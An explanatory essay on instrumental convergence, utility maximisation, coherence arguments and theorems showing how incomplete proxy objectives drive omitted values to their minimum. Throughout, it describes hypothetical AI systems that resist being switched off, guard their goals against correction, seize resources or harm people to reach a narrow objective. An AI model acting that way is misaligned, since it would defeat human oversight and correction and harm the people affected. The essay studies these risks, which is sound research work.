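# Why maximising a simple utility function could be dangerous: instrumental convergence and the case for value learning

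## Utility functions, goals and the outline of the argument

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. AI safety researchers use it as part of an argument that a highly capable AI maximising a simple, fixed objective could do great harm without anyone intending it. Such an objective leaves out things people care about, and almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. One proposed remedy is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from evidence instead of receiving a finished objective. The argument takes most of its vocabulary from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback.

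### Utility and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the word to people, robots, companies and even thermostats. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Although a list of goals looks simpler, we use numbers because goals conflict. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a machine that should play both chess and checkers. Each time it acts, it has to decide how much of one game to give up for the other. A utility function settles all such trade-offs in advance.

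Agents also seldom know exactly what their actions will bring about. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome it might have by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the action, o is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the available action with the highest expected utility.

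The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the example of someone planning a long walk and wondering whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and the walker's utilities are as follows.

| | Rain (30%) | No rain (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

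A maximiser takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain drops below 25%, it leaves the umbrella at home. Doubling every number in the table would not change either choice, because the maximiser only compares which option has the higher expected utility.

A dry walk scores 2 points less with the umbrella than without it because carrying it is a nuisance. Suppose whoever wrote the function forgot to include this. Taking the umbrella now scores 8 in rain and 10 otherwise, so it beats leaving it at home whenever there is any chance of rain, even one in a million. The calculation is still correct, but the agent will now carry an umbrella even in a desert. Much of the argument about AI concerns larger versions of this omission.

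Russell traces the advice to maximise expected value to Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century, and credits Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth with the step from money to an inner quantity called utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for instance, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), an observer can treat the agent as having a utility function and maximising its expected value. According to a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), expected utility theory is still the prevailing account of how to choose means to ends, though it faces challenges over infinite values, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

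### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

The walker chooses only once, but most agents choose repeatedly, and each choice changes what they can do next. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

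Backgammon against an opponent with fixed habits is an example. Each state is a position and a dice roll, the actions are legal moves, and the probabilities come from the dice and the opponent's habits. A reward is a number that the agent receives at a step, here perhaps 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, so a backgammon policy specifies a move for every position and roll.

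A reinforcement learning system tries to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the discounted sum. Reward differs slightly from utility because it applies to only one step. The discounted sum covers a whole course of events, so it serves as a utility function.

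In what Russell calls the "standard model", people define an objective and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. This approach covers route planners as well as reinforcement learning, and Russell points out that economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which is instrumental for nearly everyone because they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

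The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People usually value their survival for its own sake. A chess machine need not, but it may still have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016) makes roughly this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and adds that a nine-year-old nephew finds the logic easy while very smart people still dispute it. Both reactions may be fair, because the inference is simple but assumes a machine that has a goal about the future, foresees being switched off and plans around it.

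### The paperclip maximiser and Minsky's machine

Two thought experiments recur throughout the literature. The better known comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paperclips to help show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a serious mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

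The other is older and comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the version given in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs more efficiently. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

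The first goal is a manufacturing job with no natural end and the second is a problem in pure mathematics that a single proof would complete, yet both machines end up taking the planet. They do so without any ill will towards people, because each has an objective that covers only one thing, is very good at finding means to it, and has no term in its calculation for what those means destroy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a case from Soares's earlier work in which the goal is admirable. A highly capable system instructed to cure cancer might kidnap human test subjects, or spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

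These stories are meant to illustrate a structure, not to predict what will happen. Bostrom called the 2003 paper's contents "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips are a useful example because nobody is likely to build a machine that maximises them, and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

The problem in Minsky's example has also since been solved. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* counts it among the biggest achievements of AI-assisted mathematics so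 far. Finding the proof did not destroy the Earth, but that is only weak evidence against the argument. Minsky's machine has the proof as its only goal and would gain a great deal from more hardware, and one successful project with AI does not show what such a machine would do.

### The argument in five premises

Without the stories, the argument runs as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable AI will act as a maximiser of some utility function.
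2. The objective it pursues will omit or misstate part of what people value.
3. For most such objectives, it is useful to survive, to have more resources and to keep one's goals unchanged.
4. The AI will pursue these means far enough to do serious harm.
5. People may find the mistake hard to correct afterwards.

The proposed conclusion is that an AI should learn what people value, and that its designers should not hand it a fixed objective.

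Two terms help state the second premise. The true utility is what the people concerned value, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy objective is what the AI actually pursues instead. Russell thinks there is "very little chance" of specifying human objectives completely and correctly once machines work in the open world, and compares the situation to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always used to undo the first two. The fifth premise is that people may get no such chance to undo their mistake. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already combined these two worries in a 1960 passage quoted in a Scientific American article. He wrote that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

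Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. It is close to common sense that resources are useful for most goals. But an AI might rent some computing time and stop there, so the claim that it would seize resources needs its own premise, the fourth. Errors in objectives are routine in engineering, and most do little damage because somebody notices and fixes them. To show that such an error could be catastrophic, the argument needs a system powerful enough to do great damage and able to stop people from fixing the error. Bostrom assumed such a system in 2003, judging it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its top goal.

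The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which imply only that giving a very capable AI a fixed and incomplete objective is dangerous. They do not establish that an AI that learns values would be safer, or that it would be safer than one with a simple objective and firm limits on how hard it pursues that objective. Russell accepts fixed objectives where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's reach, as they can for a program that only places stones on a simulated Go board.

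The argument took this form over about a decade. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) disliked the word, because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist by willpower, and restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Russell then argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the remedy is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

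### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulated it in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" is a metaphor from geometry. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point stands for a possible agent. The thesis is in the argument to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the planet would also be clever enough to see that filling it with paperclip factories is a terrible idea.

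Much here depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, so a better planner with a bad goal is better at reaching it. Bostrom concedes some exceptions in extreme cases. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

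The philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good, and that the discovery would motivate it to act. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom does not want to rest the thesis on Hume, so he describes other ways it could still be true. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. Or it might be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to their beliefs and desires.

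Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit, a philosopher, thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, and planning ability makes an agent effective whether or not a philosopher would call the agent fully rational. So even someone who believes in objective moral facts can accept the thesis, provided that a machine could plan well while lacking whatever faculty grasps those facts.

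The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely a real AI is to have bad goals. A superintelligence devoted to serving humanity is just as possible, as Bostrom had said in 2003. Bostrom's 2012 paper also claims that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, but that is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect the usual ways of training AI to produce fairly decent goals, but they can't rely on intelligence alone to produce them.

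It also does not rule out one kind of optimism. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who expect powerful AI systems to behave ethically because cooperation and trade pay. Their argument is that decent conduct is a good means to whatever final goal the machine has, so it has to be answered at the fourth premise, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do. In their model, agents do trade and cooperate, but only while this brings them more than taking what they want by force.

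## Whether a capable AI would act as a maximiser

The usual argument for the first premise starts with the claim that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, losing things it values and getting nothing in return. A clever enough agent would therefore make its preferences consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences maximises expected utility. The last step requires more assumptions than it appears to, and even if it holds, we could predict little from it about what the agent will do.

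### The money pump

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Left to itself, the agent will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy. Other people can also make money from it.

Suppose the agent is in Chicago with $100 and will pay $1 for any move to a city it prefers. A dealer offers it a move to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and the agent agrees and pays each time. It is now back where it started with $97, and after 33 such cycles it would have $1. This is a money pump, and the agent loses by its own standards, because it would rather be in Chicago with $100 than with $97.

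Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection remove only the flaws that competitors already exploit. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for flaws nobody has found yet, and would have a reason to fix them if doing so took few enough resources. In the limit, it would behave as a "rational economic agent". In the paper behind the talk, he adds that such a system would come to write down its goals as an explicit utility function.

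### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The travelling agent breaks only one rule of consistency, but the expected utility theorem requires four. The theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Below, X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

| Axiom | What it requires |
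|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |

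Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Continuity means that an agent will accept some risk of the worst outcome if the chance of the best one is high enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only to choose as if it did.

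This theorem does not involve money or exploitation. Thornley (2023) complains in *There are no coherence theorems* that AI safety writers have for years cited it and similar theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. None of them proves that. Reaching that conclusion requires a money pump argument for each axiom, and those arguments rest on assumptions about how the agent would behave.

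### Avoiding exploitation without maximising

Thornley mainly challenges the assumption of completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might have no preference between them. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

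An agent with this gap can avoid being exploited by following a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It could swap them for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't consider either swap a change for the worse, and it would end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. If it follows the policy, then after trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

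Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It looked ahead before turning down A, so at least one of B and C is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, then C is not, and the policy requires the agent to choose C. This doesn't go against its preferences, because if C were worse than B, C would also be worse than A, by transitivity.

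Real agents don't know what offers are coming, but the owner of the egg can refuse the second trade just by remembering the first. In longer sequences of trades, an agent without foresight may find that every remaining option is worse than one it gave up, but this can also happen to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley also points out that the money pumps for the other three axioms in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume completeness.

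Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour, and instead finds the flaw in the argument for continuity. Consider an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some horror, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. It violates continuity and may seem foolish, but each penny removes some risk, so this is not a money pump.

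Bales also doubts that AI developers, or the AI itself, would bother to remove every flaw. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still vote this way. Anyone who wants to cheat a company can simply lie to it, which would also work on a perfect expected utility maximiser. Perfect consistency also requires a lot of computation, and exact calculation becomes intractable once an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

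Bales is left with the weaker claim that efforts to make AI competent will push it closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where people could exploit it. That may be enough to support the argument about danger, because a paperclip maximiser could still do most of the damage even if it occasionally lost a little money in a bad trade.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

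A more serious objection is that even if the argument works, its conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. Perhaps the travelling agent wants to be in New York on Monday, Memphis on Tuesday and Chicago on Wednesday, and thinks the tour is well worth $3. Its preferences are then about whole histories of the world, and they aren't circular.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in 2018 with a construction that covers every possible agent. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, and π(h) the action that the agent's policy picks after h. Define:

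U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. We can construct such a utility function for a chess champion or for a robot that twitches at random. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximises the expected value of some utility function, we can't rule out any behaviour. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, calls the reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

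The twitching robot is a motor wired to a random number generator. The utility function that Shah's construction assigns to it rewards exact movements at exact moments, and the robot already has a perfect score, so more power would not help it. A capable planner whose utility is the total number of twitches it will ever make might look the same for a while. But its utility depends on how the future turns out, and it can nearly always raise its score with more time and energy, so it has a reason to guard its power supply and stop anyone unplugging it.

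The argument therefore needs a narrower first premise, that the AI acts as a maximiser of a fairly simple utility function over states of the world. A state is a snapshot of how things are at one time. Simplicity matters because a short rule can't list the right action for every possible history, so it must pick out some general feature, such as the number of paperclips. An agent can find ways to increase that feature in situations its designers never considered. In a note, Bales adds that the goal should be broad in scope, like a utility of 1 for every game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many.

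Omohundro warned that a chess robot would resist being switched off, but conventional chess programs became far better than any human without trying to take memory from other software. They choose among legal moves and evaluate positions on the board, so they don't consider anything outside the game.

### Ngo and his respondents

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah and doubted that anyone could make the narrower premise precise. Suppose someone wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether they succeeded, because records get lost and people forge them. A utility function over states therefore can't express this reasonable goal. A utility function over histories can, but then the twitching robot counts as a maximiser again. Defining utility over states has other problems too.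 An agent that is indifferent between all states is consistent whatever it does, and nobody ever returns to exactly the same state, since a traveller who comes back to Chicago is older and remembers the trip. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict what AI will do and talk about goal-directedness instead, even though that idea is vaguer.

One respondent suggested treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process, such as a training procedure, would favour one over the other. No such process would favour one random sequence of a robot's twitches over another, so under this rule no utility function could single out one sequence, and Shah's construction would fail. Ngo replied that this suggestion relies on facts about which goals are likely, and that coherence arguments add little once those facts are available.

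In another exchange, Ngo pointed out that an agent that acts partly at random is easy to build, even though only an extremely complicated utility function would fit its behaviour. Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, shared the intuition that random utility functions over whole histories might not favour self-preservation. But the reward functions that engineers write usually add up points over time, so an agent has to keep running to earn more. Ngo answered that a neural network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck in mediocre behaviour before it formed anything like a goal. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right to object to reasoning from optimal policies.

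Ngo's book example also suggests that requiring utility to be defined "over states" is slightly too strict. An author with that ambition has a goal about a history, but would still have plenty of use for money and a long life. The important condition seems to be that the utility depends on what happens in the world and not just on the agent's own movements.

### Training and commercial pressure

The way people build AI gives better grounds for the premise. Reinforcement learning scores a system on its results. A delivery robot that drives in circles scores badly, and training changes it until it stops doing so. Driving in circles would maximise some strange utility function, but the training doesn't use that one. Bales describes wider pressures in the same direction: engineers work to make systems more capable, the better systems survive, and AI is likely to help with the work.

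Developers also want agents that can finish long tasks. Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference wants it to find another hotel when the first is full. To do that, the agent has to keep pursuing its aim and choose steps by whether they will achieve it. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents, and objected only to deriving this from a theorem. Grace (2021) also sees reason to expect such agents, but argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still creates some pressure towards goal-directedness.

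Still, training an agent on results does not necessarily make it care about results in general. It might learn rules that happened to work in training, such as always confirming a booking, and follow them even where they no longer help. Bales notes that a trained system may resemble a maximiser mainly in situations like those it trained on. A system can also be good at planning without having a goal. Google Maps, for example, finds good routes but does nothing to make people drive them.

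### How well language models fit

Large language models, which now power most AI agents, don't satisfy the axioms automatically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar set of axioms as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture", and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats the four axioms above as something to test.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models have consistent preferences and whether they act on them. The researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's answers. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so from their answers alone the models looked much like expected utility maximisers.

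The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Judges who couldn't see the offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the same prompt without the appeal. The models' work got worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so they were not simply ignoring the offer.

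An agent maximising the utilities in those rankings would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. An agent maximising the quality of its essays would already have been doing its best, so the appeal would have made no difference. These models behaved in neither way, but they may not have believed in the sponsor, and none was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The tasks were also short pieces of writing, while the argument from training and commercial pressure is strongest for agents that work towards a result over many steps.

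## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

An incomplete objective is dangerous only if a maximiser harms the things that are missing from it. MindStudio's company blog post *Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment* describes Russell's version of the story about an AI told to cure cancer, in which the AI might experiment on millions of people because that is the fastest route to a cure. If the objective covers only how soon a cure arrives, a two-year plan that kills a million people scores higher than a ten-year plan that kills nobody.

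Russell (2014) argued more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of them. Russell's 2022 essay made a much stronger claim, that a highly competent machine, together with people who can't specify their preferences perfectly, is "all that is needed to assure catastrophe". Several researchers have since tried to work out mathematically where the truth lies between "often" and "assure".

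A maximiser pursues extremes only when they serve its objective. If harming people did nothing to speed up the cure, the AI would have no reason to harm them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that Russell's claim is probably true when a system pushes the variables in its objective to values that would not otherwise occur. The claim is less obvious when those variables only need to reach plausible values. For example, a laboratory can complete one ordinary drug trial this year without kidnapping anyone.

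### A world with one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim. It describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value and always prefer more of. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

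In the model, people can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then moves the world through feasible states and, in the long run, maximises the proxy.

The theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose one of them is still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed part of the budget to increase an attribute the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the original state can't be the one where the proxy is highest.

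Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. All four attributes compete for users' attention and space on the screen. As the software optimises the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

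In a smaller example, an AI planner has 12 square kilometres to divide among housing (x), farmland (y) and woodland (z). True utility is √x + √y + √z, so each extra square kilometre given to one use is worth less than the one before. The proxy is √x + √y, which leaves out woodland.

| Housing, farmland, woodland | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 (start) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
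| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 (end) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. True utility also rises at first, because the district needed more housing and farmland, and it peaks when the three shares are equal. It then falls to well below where it started, with most of the drop at the very end. With one square kilometre of woodland left, people are still slightly better off than at the start, so an inspector who visited then might reasonably conclude that the proxy was working.

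The planner cuts down the woodland because it needs the land. If the law protected those 8 square kilometres, the planner could divide only the other 4. It would put 2 into housing and 2 into farmland and leave the trees alone, even though its objective still gave them no value. Leaving something out of the objective does harm only when that thing uses resources the AI could put towards its objective.

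In the model this is always so, because the cost C rises with every attribute. How well that fits the real world depends on how much the AI controls. A planner with a fixed plot of land can't gain anything by ruining people's friendships, but a system that could redirect most of the matter and energy on Earth would be competing for resources with far more of what people value, since people and everything they own use matter and energy too. So the theorem fits a very powerful AI better than a weak one, and the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that the AI would actually take resources on that scale.

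### How much people could lose

True utility in the land example can't fall below zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds in which it can fall without limit. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u.

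Under this compactness condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring true utility down to or below any chosen level, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough for that level. The converse also holds. If this happens for every incomplete proxy and every utility level, the compactness condition must be true.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximising a proxy does harm, and gives an example that shows both how the theorem works and where it falls short. The example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it gives happiness of about 4.25 and beauty of 0, so true utility is about 4.25, compared with a possible maximum of about 6.64.

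If beauty could fall to −10, the planner would push it there, even though happiness would rise only to about 4.32 and true utility would be about −5.7. With a floor of −100, true utility would be about −95.7. An incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm in this way because the planner keeps lowering beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness, while each unit of beauty lost reduces true utility by the same amount as before.

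But the floor may not be that low. If the world starts with 2 of each feature, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 under the original floor, so people end up better off. Neth therefore thinks the compactness condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, as in the land example.

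Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy ignores is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Because the robot drives ignored attributes to their floors, it must then leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may gain from publishing a few more papers of slightly lower significance, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

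The land example meets this condition, since the district's true utility starts at 5.66 and can't exceed 4.90 without woodland. A district with half a square kilometre each of housing and farmland and 11 of woodland would not meet it. Its true utility is 4.73, so its residents would gain slightly even if the planner cut down every tree. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded". That seems right for most of what an AI might sacrifice. Few people would accept a world without any freedom or any privacy in exchange for much more of something else.

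This conclusion is much more modest than unlimited loss, but it is enough for the argument about AI. It applies only to the long run, though. As Neth points out, the model does not determine how quickly the decline arrives, and an AI that stops early may do only good.

### Proxies that count everything

Neth also objects that a proxy can be simpler than the true utility without omitting any attribute. Someone who knows that x and y both matter, but not how much each matters, might use x + y instead of the correct weighted sum. The theorems about omitted attributes do not apply to this kind of proxy.

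Some mistakes of this kind do little harm. Suppose the planner counts woodland but gives it half the weight it should have, so that the proxy is √x + √y + ½√z. The planner will then choose about 5.33 square kilometres each of housing and farmland and 1.33 of woodland. True utility is 5.77, a little below the maximum of 6 and above the starting point.

A proxy that includes everything of value can still do worse than one that leaves something out, if it is wrong about how the items trade off at the extremes. Suppose the proxy is 1.01x + y + z. It includes all three uses of land and weights them almost correctly, with housing only 1% too high. But it omits the square roots, so the twelfth square kilometre of housing scores as much as the first. The planner therefore turns the whole district into housing, and true utility falls to 3.46, compared with 4.90 for the proxy that left out woodland.

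*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves a general result about this kind of error. In its set-up, a function f measures the value of each world state to people, and g measures its value to the AI. Researchers can't make g identical to f. They can only ensure that it passes some test of similarity, and any g that passes counts as a proxy. They then release the AI, which makes states with high g increasingly probable as its power grows.

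Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic for f if the expected value of f falls to its lowest possible level as the AI's power grows without limit. This must hold for any initial probabilities and any way the AI optimises. In a partial version, they call g η-catastrophic if the expected value of f always ends up at or below η, where η is a number less than the best possible value.

To pass the test in one of the three models, the proxy g must rise with every attribute that people care about, but it may trade attributes off at different rates. The relevant states are on the frontier, where increasing one attribute requires reducing another. If the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less.

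So the worst such a proxy can do is take the world to the worst point on the frontier. For the planner, the frontier consists of every way of using all 12 square kilometres, and its worst points give all the land to a single use. The proxy with the 1% error ends up at one of these points. No proxy that counts all three uses could do more harm, because it would never leave land empty. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

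A proxy of this kind can be fully catastrophic only if there is a feasible state such that no other is better on every attribute or worse on every attribute. That state can then be both the best for the AI and the worst for people. The paper describes this condition as "possible, but not terribly natural". The result therefore gives more reason to expect worlds where some attributes are high and others low than worlds that are worthless.

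### One wrong value among many

Cross and colleagues' other two models leave out the attributes and test only how often g agrees with f. The finite model has a fixed number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which g and f differ.

They illustrate this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. Turning slows a train down, and the trains crash if both turn.

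| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three settings out of four, but it will choose the crash. The error does harm because it changes which state scores highest. If the AI had wrongly given the crash a value of 0.8, going straight would still have scored higher, and the error would have done no harm.

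With only four settings, anyone could check them all. A network of 20 switches has more than a million settings, and an AI that valued one of them wrongly would agree with people on more than 99.9999% of them. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, the test excludes catastrophic proxies only if it allows no errors.

The danger is lower if people regard many states as perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 states, 200 of them perfect, and people use at least three different values. A proxy that wrongly gives a disaster a score of 1 would only tie it with the perfect states, and an AI might choose one of those instead. To be catastrophic in the strict sense, the proxy must also misjudge all 200 perfect states, making at least 201 errors. Even a fairly loose test would rule out such a proxy. But the tie is still worrying, because an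 AI that is indifferent between a perfect world and a disaster might pick the disaster.

In the continuous model, a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions. It could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms, for example. The functions f and g are continuous and take values from 0 to 1. On randomly drawn states, g must rarely differ from f by more than a set tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small the tolerance and however rare the larger differences.

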